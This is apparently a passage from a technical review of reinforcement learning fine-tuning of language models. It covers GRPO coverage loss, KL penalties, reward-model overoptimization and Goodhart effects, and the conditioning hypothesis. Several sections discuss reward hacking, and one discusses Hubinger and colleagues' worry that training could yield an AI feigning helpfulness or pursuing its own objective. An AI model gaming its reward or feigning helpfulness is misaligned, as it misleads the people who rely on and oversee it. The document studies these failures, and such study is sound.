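Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, point to missed solutions as a cause of narrowing in GRPO too. GRPO learns from a group only if it contains both successes and failures. If μ is the chance of a correct sample and τ the chance of a particular rare kind of correct sample, a group of N samples produces an update without containing that rare kind with probability

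(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For D in the four-answer example, μ = 0.20 and τ = 0.05. The probability that a group produces an update without including D is 24% for N = 2, 50% for N = 8 and 19% for N = 32. It is lower for groups of two because they often produce no update, and for groups of 32 because they usually include D. Groups of eight, a common size, often reinforce C without including D, and D can then lose probability even while the total pass rate rises.

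Plyusov and colleagues reduce the size of updates from groups that are already mostly correct. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with groups of eight, this raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% for GRPO and from 69.3% to 72.5% for its variant DAPO. Diversity improved without a change to the target, which supports an explanation based on training.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a model for writing several different answers in one response. On short programming tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way produced 1.35 correct programs per set, compared with 0.98 from repeated sampling of a model trained to give single answers. Developers can therefore get variety by rewarding it. The result doesn't show why the usual reward reduces variety, because the new model has its earlier answers in context and can avoid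 repeating them.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) made coverage central to a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better than their base models with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made models more likely to produce solutions the base model could already reach, without adding new ones. Models that learned from a stronger model's solutions did gain coverage.

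The curves cross because training can raise the average success rate for a single attempt while lowering the success rate on hard problems. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.5 to 0.99 and lowers it on another from 0.02 to 0.001. The average for a single attempt rises from 26% to 50%, but the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 61%.

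Lucky guesses can inflate a base model's coverage. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are integers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some correct answers to hard problems and found valid derivations for most of those problems. Lean proofs avoid this difficulty because a guess at the conclusion isn't a proof, so the fall in coverage under GRPO in Lean is stronger evidence than a similar fall on problems with numerical answers.

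Chaudhry's coverage figures fit Yue and colleagues' conclusion but give it little support. The base model solved 98 of the 100 problems within 64 attempts, so a trained model could have solved at most two more. The program also checked only the final integer.

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, is the best-known evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model solves. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. Gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, coverage stayed the same or shrank.

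A starting model that fails every attempt at a puzzle may still be able to solve it, since the samples can miss a rare solution. But such misses would not easily explain repeated failure across a whole family of puzzles, so *ProRL* is good evidence that training can make it practical to find solutions that were previously too rare. It is weaker evidence that training can produce solutions with no precursor in the starting model.

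The training recipe may partly explain why *ProRL*'s results differ from those of Yue and colleagues. *ProRL* used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one. Each replacement lets the model move further from the original base, just as repeated tilts combine into a single tilt with a smaller β. The longer run and wider range of tasks also gave the model more chances to learn steps on easy problems that it could use on hard ones.

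Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, define sharpening differently, as raising the probability of texts that are already likely under the base model, whether or not they are correct. One way is to square every text's probability and rescale. In the four-answer example, this raises the probability of A, the worst answer, from 0.50 to 0.68 and lowers the mean reward from 0.75 to 0.39.

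They trained one model to maximize the base model's log-probability and another to answer correctly, using the same reinforcement learning code. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three competition tests, with the chance of success in one attempt followed by that in 16:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.5% / 45.6% | 27.6% / 40.0% | 9.4% / 21.1% |
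| Sharpening, stopped early | 35.4% / 60.0% | 28.5% / 53.3% | 13.6% / 30.0% |
| Sharpening, full run | 12.0% / 23.3% | 19.9% / 25.6% | 4.9% / 10.0% |
| Correctness reward, full run | 40.9% / 66.7% | 32.2% / 52.2% | 16.6% / 32.2% |

Full sharpening failed because short texts tend to have higher probabilities, so the model's answers kept getting shorter. When Mittal and colleagues trained on responses of a fixed length, the collapse mostly disappeared. A correctness reward worked better and didn't need early stopping.

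This rules out the idea that all the gains from reinforcement learning come from making the model more confident in its most likely texts. It doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' claim that training selects correct solutions the base model already produces, because filtering with a verifier also selects such solutions and can favour ones that are unlikely under the base model.

The improvement at 16 attempts isn't evidence of new abilities either. Early-stopped sharpening achieved most or all of it on each test, although its reward contained no information about correctness. This may be because sharpening shortened the answers. Training limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which is short for competition problems, so some of the gain may come from finishing within that limit. In the Lean experiment, the base model caught up with GRPO only at about 16 attempts, so a test that stops there could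 easily miss a loss of coverage.

The evidence suggests that most short training runs on narrow tasks sharpen the starting model, in Yue and colleagues' sense. It doesn't support a general limit on what reinforcement learning can reach. Longer and broader training has produced solutions that didn't appear in hundreds of samples from the starting model, and changing the divergence or the update rule can prevent much of the loss of coverage.

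### Staying near the base without a penalty

On-policy training may keep a model close to its base even without a KL penalty (β = 0). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with β = 0 could match supervised fine-tuning on a new task while staying closer to the base model and forgetting less. Methods that learned from the current model's own samples stayed closer whether or not they used failed samples, so the source of the data mattered more than negative feedback.

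This happens because on-policy training can reinforce only what the model already writes. If many behaviours would solve a task, the model usually finds ones that were already fairly likely. Supervised training on outside demonstrations instead moves the model towards whatever the demonstrator wrote. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, on-policy training with a pass/fail reward converges to the successful policy closest to the base.

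Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training depends on the data. If the demonstrations are filtered samples from the base model, their distribution is already the closest to the base model among those that always pass the filter. In a toy image task, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the set of correct labels closest to the base model, and supervised training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

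Plain gradient ascent doesn't satisfy the idealized conditions exactly. When the verifier accepts C or D, it drifts towards always answering C, which has a KL of 1.90 nats from the base. That is closer than always answering D, at 3.00 nats, but farther than the filtered distribution, which at 1.61 nats is the closest distribution that always passes the verifier. On-policy training's bias towards the base also gives no protection when the reward favours unusual behaviour.

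A trained model can also be far from the base model in KL even when the base model gives its outputs a high likelihood. Kruszewski and colleagues took one Lean problem and drew 16 proofs from each trained model. All these proofs had a low perplexity under the base model, which means that their tokens were, on average, easy for it to predict. The 16 proofs from the GRPO-trained model were identical. A 300-token proof with a perplexity of 1.1 has a probability of about e⁻²⁹ under the base model, so a model that always writes that proof is about 29 nats from the base in KL.

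## Reweighting by an imperfect reward

Most rewards are proxies, so a completion can score well because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. Let U be a completion's proxy reward, V its true quality and X = U − V the error. Filtering, best-of-n and the exponential tilt all preserve the base model's relative probabilities among completions with the same proxy reward. Reweighting therefore changes how often each value of U occurs, but not the average true quality at that value. Whether it helps depends on how average true quality varies with U under the base model.

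### Normally distributed errors

Suppose V and X are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.75. Then U has variance 1 + 0.5625 = 1.5625 and standard deviation 1.25, and its correlation with V is 0.8. True quality accounts for 64% of the variance in U, and completions with proxy reward u have an average true quality of 0.64u. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in true quality is the correlation, 0.8, times the gain in the proxy.

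Best-of-100 raises the proxy by 2.51 standard deviations, or 3.13 points. Of these, 2.01 points are true quality and 1.13 are error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They call the shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under this rule, stronger selection increases the shortfall but never lowers true quality.

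For the exponential tilt, independent errors do even less harm. The weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so V has the same distribution as if the developer had used a perfect reward with the same β. The error only increases the distance from the base model, from 0.50/β² to 0.78/β² nats.

### Errors with heavier tails

Now suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1, while the true quality V is still normal and independent of the error. Completions with a proxy reward above 3 have an average true quality of about 1.28. This average falls to 0.31 for proxy rewards above 10 and to 0.03 for those above 100, close to the base model's average of 0.

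This happens because large errors are much more common than exceptional quality. The error exceeds 10 in one of every 1,000 completions, while true quality exceeds 6 in only about one in a billion. Nearly every completion with a proxy reward above 10 therefore has ordinary quality and a large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a general class of distributions. They assume that V has a finite mean, that X is independent of V, and that X is subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them makes up almost all of it. They also assume that the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Under these assumptions, the average true quality of accepted completions returns to the base model's average as the threshold on U rises. If the tail of X instead falls faster than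 any exponential and V has no upper limit, average true quality grows without bound.

### Unlimited proxy reward at vanishing KL

Kwa and colleagues' main theorem applies when the base model's proxy rewards have a finite mean and are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is then a model with a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text.

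One can construct such a model by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of completions that score above t, while keeping relative probabilities unchanged among those completions and among the rest. The table shows the results for a proxy reward that exceeds t with probability t⁻³, when that probability is raised to t⁻⁰·⁸. The last column gives the most that true quality could rise at the same KL, assuming true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

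| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL from the base, nats | Largest possible gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.056 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |
| 1 billion | 0.000006% | 95 | 0.000003 | 0.002 |

The model almost always behaves like the base and very rarely produces an output with an enormous proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. It requires true quality to be light-tailed, but the error doesn't have to be independent of true quality. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the result, nothing is guaranteed when true quality is heavy-tailed, and average true quality could even fall to minus infinity.

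For the penalized objective, heavy tails make the average of exp(U/β) infinite at every β, so the exponential tilt doesn't exist and the objective has no maximum. The theorem shows that harmful models with a tiny KL exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training, which might still improve true quality. They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed value. To raise its score further without raising the KL, the model has to make its errors more extreme while reducing either their frequency or the quality of its answers. They argue that once the score is high, reducing quality allows a much larger gain in score than reducing the frequency of errors, so true quality would probably end up near the base model's average.

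A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but bounding can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose developer bounds its reward, so that a ruinous loss lowers the reward no more than a large one does.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

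They also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate highly, because random samples give little information about extreme scores. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. If rewards were normally distributed, a tilt with the same KL would raise the mean by about five standard deviations.

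These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed on ordinary text, though a stronger search might find higher scores. A language model with a length limit has only finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The practical question is whether some texts have errors large enough to outweigh their rarity.

Light tails also don't guarantee good results when the error depends on true quality. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues suppose that V is standard normal and that the proxy is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet as the threshold on U rises, nearly all accepted completions come from the middle range, so their average true quality can't settle above 1. (The footnote gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because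 completions near the top of the range need the smallest error to pass.)

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. Human judgements were too expensive, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized a GPT-3-style model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

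In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, and with a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b ln d)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Under this curve, the gold score returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the KL. Under the reinforcement learning curve, it returns to that level at e times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL.

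Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when optimization moves outside the range of texts on which the proxy learned to predict quality. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy also gives high scores to answers that are far too long. Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because true quality never falls under them. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they were more robust. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

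At the same KL, reinforcement learning produced less improvement and less overoptimization than best-of-n. The equal-reward property helps explain the difference. Best-of-n only moves probability between reward levels, while reinforcement learning can also change style or wording in ways that increase the KL but don't affect the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

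At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Their gold standard was a neural network similar to the proxies, so the experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model's judgements and what people want.

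*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods like DPO, which train no separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements serve as the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) combined the KL and the amount of preference data in one formula. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation for both best-of-n and tilting.

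### Coverage

A proxy can be accurate on average and still mislead a method that seeks out its mistakes. The coverage constant measures how strongly a distribution q concentrates on completions that are rare under the base model:

C = Σ q(y)² / p(y)

Let p be the base model, q the reweighted distribution, and C the average of q/p over samples from q. C equals 1 if q = p and grows as q favors completions that are rarer under p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward's average error under q is at most √(C × mean squared error under p). For best-of-n, C is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so this bound on the average overestimate grows roughly with the square root of n.

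Aminian and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, with proving that best-of-n overoptimizes at large n when the reward model's error is fixed. n must be large enough for the draws to include good completions, but small enough that they don't include badly overrated ones. The proposed remedy is to penalize the χ² divergence, which is C − 1, instead of the KL. The optimal weight on a completion then rises linearly with its reward instead of exponentially.

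The choice of weights can matter a great deal. Suppose a base model gives a correct answer 1% of the time, with a proxy reward of 1, and a flawed answer 0.01% of the time, with a proxy reward of 2. All its other answers are useless and score 0. The root-mean-square error of this proxy is only 0.02. Each row below uses the setting that gives the most correct answers:

| Method | Setting | Correct | Flawed |
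|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | proxy reward of at least 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| χ² penalty | weight proportional to reward | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Best-of-n | n = 460 | 94.6% | 4.5% |
| Exponential tilt | β = 0.22 | 33.4% | 33.3% |

The tilt does badly because any β small enough to make correct answers common makes flawed ones at least as common. Capping the proxy reward at 1 would remove the problem, since the tilt would then reweight correct and flawed answers equally.

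Aminian and colleagues find that soft best-of-n reduces overoptimization by selecting more smoothly, especially when the proxy is poor. In the example, ordinary best-of-50,000 returns a correct answer 0.7% of the time, while the soft version with β = 0.22 returns one about a third of the time. Smoothing therefore helps when n is too large, but choosing n well helps much more.

### Where to stop

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which more optimization lowers true quality. They prove that, for methods such as best-of-n and any bounded, non-negative true reward, true quality can follow only four patterns as optimization increases: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

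That statement is too broad. Suppose we rank completions by proxy reward, and true quality is 0 below the 50th percentile, 1 from the 50th to the 99th, 0 from the 99th to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The average true quality of best-of-n is then 0.49 at n = 1, 0.93 at n = 6, about 0.05 at n = 460 and 0.63 at n = 10,000, so it changes direction twice. The four-case result does hold for best-of-n if average true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises.

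When it does hold, a developer can search for a single best setting. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, does this for best-of-n, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, using completions scored by both the proxy and true rewards. In their experiments, this tuning reduced reward hacking. The method needs some reliable measurements of true quality, and a setting that works on one set of prompts may be wrong for another.

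### Bounds on proxy error and ensembles

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the true reward lost by tilting with a proxy instead of the true reward at the same β. The error enters the formula as exp(X/β), so a small β can greatly magnify it. They use this to explain why aggressive optimization leads to reward hacking. But this explanation holds only if the error depends on the true reward. If the two are independent, as in the Gaussian example, the loss is zero at every β.

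They also prove that, for bounded rewards, the loss is at most the product of a β-dependent constant, the standard deviation of the true reward, and the proxy's root-mean-square error under the base model. Averaging several reward models reduces this error. If the models are independent draws from a training process whose errors average to zero on every completion, the expected loss with k models shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

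Reward models trained on the same human judgements are unlikely to meet this condition. If raters prefer confident answers to accurate ones, every model in the ensemble may learn the same preference, and averaging won't remove it. Wang and colleagues calculate the effect of shared errors in a simple case where models vote on yes-or-no questions. If each model alone is right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote of ten models is right 99.9% of the time. If the correlation between the models is 0.5, the vote of ten is right 91% of the time, and adding more models can't raise this above about 92%. Wang and colleagues therefore fit the weights of the ensemble to a small set of examples with known true rewards.

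### Does training break correlations that filtering preserves?

In the forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), Buck Shlegeris writes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) doesn't seem worse than prompting or filtering for making a model helpful. The commenter davidad disagrees. He argues that people often approve of answers that merely look well reasoned, but that in human writing this appearance correlates somewhat with real coherence, and the base model has learned that correlation. Filtering for approval keeps the correlation, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can produce the appearance without the coherence.

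Erik Jenner used two correlated normal variables, a proxy score and true quality, to illustrate the difference between selecting samples and changing parameters. With a correlation of 0.8, picking the highest proxy score out of 1,000 samples raises true quality by 2.59 standard deviations. A change of parameters could raise the average proxy score as much as this selection does and leave true quality unchanged.

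Shlegeris replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at the exponential tilt, and that he didn't expect the tilt to cause more of this trouble than best-of-n. The equal-reward property supports his view at the optimum. In Jenner's example, the tilt that raises the proxy by 3.24 standard deviations has a KL of 5.25 nats and raises true quality by the same 2.59. Raising the proxy by that much without changing true quality would take 14.59 nats. The extra 9.34 nats come entirely from changing the relative proportions of completions with equal proxy scores, so an exact optimizer would not make that change.

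A trained model that does not match the tilted distribution has no such guarantee. Sam Marks gave an example in which a model divides a fixed amount of weight among three components. One makes its output both true and persuasive, one only true, and one only persuasive. Suppose the components start with equal weights, their average strengths are 1, 1 and 2, and each strength has a standard deviation of 1. The base model then averages 0.67 for truth and 1 for persuasiveness. Reinforcement learning for persuasiveness puts all the weight on the third component, which raises average persuasiveness to 2 and lowers truth to 0. Base-model outputs with a persuasiveness of 2 average 1.17 for truth.

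Paul Christiano pointed out that this model can't represent the distribution that filtering produces. He argued that, with a KL penalty, only such a limitation can cause the mismatch. Marks accepted that the example depends on limited capacity, but doubted that a real model could closely match a tilted distribution after fine-tuning. The PPO and GRPO experiments partly support his doubt, since they ended well below the reward–KL frontier. Imperfect optimization also matters, because plain gradient ascent favours the likelier of two equally rewarded answers even when the model could keep their proportions. This drift lowers true quality only if the likelier answer is worse.

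Filtering isn't always safer than fine-tuning, because preserving correlations at each proxy level doesn't help if the highest levels consist mostly of errors. Jenner noted that filtering may seem safer only because nobody filters hard enough to match the scores of a fine-tuned model. But the exact exponential tilt can be far worse than filtering, even though both preserve proportions at equal reward. A commenter called LawrenceC described a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100 and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. A filter that accepts rewards above 99 returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 samples. To keep it below 1% of outputs, the tilt needs a β of about 10,800, at which the average reward of the ordinary sentences rises by only 0.08.

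Shlegeris cited Gao and colleagues' finding that proxy and gold scores have a similar relationship under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which is evidence against a large difference between the two methods in that setting. But davidad was concerned about the gap between a rater's quick approval and what a group of people would conclude after long study, which a gold reward model doesn't measure. A more direct test would have careful judges compare base-model and fine-tuned completions with the same proxy score. If the fine-tuned ones were worse, training would have broken a correlation that filtering preserves.

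## Is a fine-tuned model still a selection from the base model?

The reweighting formulas describe probabilities, but some researchers also draw a conclusion from them about what kind of system fine-tuning produces. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call this conclusion the RLHF conditioning hypothesis in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). On this view, RLHF leaves a model that still predicts text, but under an added condition. The main alternative is that RLHF produces an agent that pursues reward.

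The hypothesis builds on an idea that the pseudonymous writer janus popularized in 2022, that a language model continues a text by simulating whatever might have produced it, such as a novelist or an argument on a web forum. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) similarly describes a fine-tuned model as still a model of human text, slightly skewed towards words that raters approve of. Korbak distinguishes the theorem that the optimum of the KL-penalized objective is a posterior from the hypothesis that models trained in practice are best seen as conditioned predictors.

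Whether the hypothesis is true matters for safety. If it is, a developer can look for a safe condition and design a reward that imposes it. If training has instead produced an agent with its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect a different condition to stop it from pursuing that objective.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument for the hypothesis has four premises:

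1. The base model predicts text by simulating the processes that produce it.
2. The target of fine-tuning is a posterior over the base model's outputs.
3. Training reaches that target.
4. The trained model also behaves like a conditioned simulator on prompts outside its training data.

A network's accuracy at next-token prediction doesn't show how it makes its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues list alternatives to simulation, from a loose collection of heuristics to an agent that predicts well only to gain power later. They defend the simulation view by arguing that what people write depends on their surroundings, so a strong predictor needs a model of the world and not just of individual authors. Once a network has a world model, accurate prediction is a very simple goal to specify, so training is less likely to produce a different goal. This argument shows only that the simulator premise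 is plausible. The formulas for filtering and tilting hold whatever happens inside the network, so the premise matters mainly for predicting behaviour on new prompts.

The posterior in the second premise exists only if there is a KL penalty, but many recipes now omit it and others use a very small one. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001, which in Bayesian terms amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. Hubinger and colleagues reply that early stopping and PPO's limit on each update act as implicit penalties. They cite Gao and colleagues' finding that an explicit penalty did not increase gold reward at a given KL. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is about how much reward a model gets and doesn't address the hypothesis, which is about how the model generalizes.

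Even an exact posterior can be conditioned on something the developer didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness could favour text by a helpful AI or by an AI pretending to be helpful. Suppose 90% of the base model's answers imitate sincere advisers and 10% imitate flatterers. Raters approve each sincere answer with probability 0.3 and each flattering one with probability 0.9. Conditioning on one approval raises the flatterers' share to 25%. If the reward is the log-probability of approval and β = 0.1, fine-tuning is equivalent to conditioning on ten independent approvals, and the flatterers' share exceeds 99.9%. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking people how likely an output is to have some definite property and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward, so that developers at least know what the condition is.

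The evidence against the third premise is strong. PPO and GRPO ended well short of the best trade-off between reward and KL, and GRPO lost variety that its target would have kept. Hubinger and colleagues accept that such narrowing departs from the posterior and may be a sign of other departures. But they think it may also help, because a base model spreads its probability widely enough to write things no person would, and a narrower model may do so less often.

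The derivation treats each prompt separately, so we can't use it to predict what happens on prompts that training never covered. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways fine-tuning could turn a predictor into an agent. Training might start with a simulation of a helpful person, keep the part that plans and pursues goals, and discard the rest as unnecessary. Or storing a complicated condition might take more of the network's capacity than storing a simple goal plus a general ability to work out what earns reward. Prompting avoids this second problem because the condition is in the text. They suggest mixing ordinary pretraining data into fine-tuning, or penalizing KL, so that the model has to remain a good general predictor. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

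### A trivial and a substantive version

Almost any fine-tuned model m is trivially a selection from its base p if the weights on completions can be anything. The claim becomes substantive if the weights must be moderate and depend on a completion only through the reward used in training.

The KL divergence shows how far a model departs from the requirement that only reward matters, because it splits exactly into two parts:

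KL(m, p) = KL between the two reward distributions + average KL within each reward level

The within-level part compares the two models' distributions over completions that have the same reward, averaged over the rewards of completions sampled from m. It is zero for filtering, best-of-n and the exponential tilt. In the four-answer example with the C-or-D verifier, a model that always answers C is 1.90 nats from the base. Always passing the verifier accounts for 1.61 nats, and the other 0.29 come from never answering D, which the verifier also accepts.

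The unexplained part can be much larger in a real model. A model that always writes the same Lean proof, as the GRPO-trained one did in 16 samples, could be about 29 nats from its base. If the base model proved the theorem half the time, correctness would account for only 0.69 of those nats. Such a model is a selection from the base in the trivial sense, but the verifier's judgement explains very little of the selection. The rest isn't necessarily harmful, since it only selects among correct proofs.

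### How much a KL limit allows

"Moderate" could refer to the average weight or the largest one. Limiting KL, the average log weight, restricts rare events, but not very tightly.

Let an event have probability ε under the base model and x under the fine-tuned model, and let d be the KL divergence between them. If we record only whether the event happened, the data-processing inequality says that the KL can't increase, so

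d ≥ x ln(x/ε) + (1 − x) ln( (1 − x)/(1 − ε) )

Separating the terms in x from the terms in ε turns the right-hand side into

x ln(1/ε) + (1 − x) ln( 1/(1 − ε) ) − h(x)

where h(x) is the entropy of a two-way choice. The middle term is never negative and h(x) is at most ln 2, so d ≥ x ln(1/ε) − ln 2. Solving for x gives a bound that also appears in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017):

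x ≤ (d + ln 2) / ln(1/ε)

A particular 1,000-token text with an average of 1 nat per token has probability ε = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the base model. With d = 10, the bound is 10.69/1,000, or about 1.07%, and the exact maximum is 1.01%. A fine-tuned model with a KL of only 10 nats could therefore give, in about one of every hundred answers, a text that the base model would never write in practice.

Best-of-n gives far more protection at the same KL, because its n-fold cap still applies at the 60,000 or so draws needed to reach 10 nats:

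| Probability under the base model | Bound from a KL of 10 nats | Cap for best-of-n at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 77% | 6% |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10.7% | e⁻⁸⁹ |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1.07% | e⁻⁹⁸⁹ |

The KL bound falls slowly as the base probability ε shrinks, because it depends on ε only through its logarithm. Squaring ε halves the KL bound, whereas the cap for best-of-n shrinks in proportion to ε.

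For the exponential tilt, the largest possible weight ratio is exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. With R = 3 and β = 1, no completion becomes more than about 20 times as likely. With R = 1 and β = 0.001, the limit is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to matter in practice. A tilt's weights depend only on the reward, but they are moderate only if R/β is small. When the concern is a rare disaster, "moderate" should mean that the largest weight is capped.

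KL is still a better limit than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a developer limits total variation instead, only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely, even if the base model is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

### Small changes over long outputs

The KL over a whole text is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. At 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer is 10 nats from the base model and a 50,000-token chain of reasoning is 1,000 nats from it. At that distance, even for an event with base probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound on its probability under the fine-tuned model is above 1 and so doesn't rule it out.

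Cohen and colleagues tested what a model can do when its total KL from the base model is limited over the whole text. They used Mixtral, an open language model, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and fine-tuned the teacher. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. A special network layer kept the teacher's total KL within 10 or 20 nats in transcripts of 256 tokens.

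With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the student tended to answer empty messages with empty replies. The first few empty turns used up much of the budget. After that, the base model itself predicted more empty turns, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the pattern was similar but less complete. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the 20-nat teacher won only 11.3% of comparisons against the base model, and the 10-nat teacher won 15.3%.

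Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total KL, because KL per token can look small. Spread over the whole transcript, 20 nats is less than 0.08 per token. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower KL per token, but empty turns were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues also doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. The fine-tuned teacher was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

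### Conditioning on ratings

In late 2022, alignment researchers debated in online forums whether developers should replace RLHF with a more literal form of conditioning. A developer would collect ratings of texts, put each rating at the start of its text, and train a model, called a decision transformer, to predict the result. To get a good answer, a user would supply a high rating and let the model continue. Korbak found that a related method, conditional training, was the best of those he tried for using human preferences during pretraining.

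Supporters of conditioning claimed two advantages. First, the model learns the whole range of texts that earn a given rating, so its answers should stay varied, whereas reinforcement learning removes any variation that affects the reward. Second, a user can ask for a rating that is good but not extreme, which leaves less room to exploit raters' mistakes. Supporters conceded that performance tends to be worse, because predicting text at every rating is harder than writing highly rated text. They also conceded that the method still exploits raters to some extent, and that variety may matter less for systems that act in the world.

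Critics replied that reinforcement learning does not inherently turn a model into an agent. With or without it, a model produces a probability distribution over the next token, and base models already imitate people who pursue goals. They also pointed to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to imitate its predecessors' highly rated samples. Its answers seemed to have narrowed in the same way, although its training used no explicit reinforcement learning.

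Supporters answered that training on a model's own selected outputs may amount to reinforcement learning, a view Hubinger and colleagues share. The equivalence holds exactly for a single on-policy step. The critics thought too much fine-tuning of any kind was a more likely explanation, but neither side had a controlled comparison.

Bayes' rule makes part of this dispute precise. A perfectly trained decision transformer samples from

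p(y | rating) = p(y) × P(rating | y) / P(rating)

Conditioning the base model on a rating also reweights it. Since P(rating | y) is at most 1, no completion becomes more than 1/P(rating) times as likely. If only the top 1% of base-model samples earn the rating, conditioning on it multiplies any completion's probability by at most 100, and the KL divergence from the base model is at most about 4.6 nats. An exponential tilt with a small β has no comparable bound.

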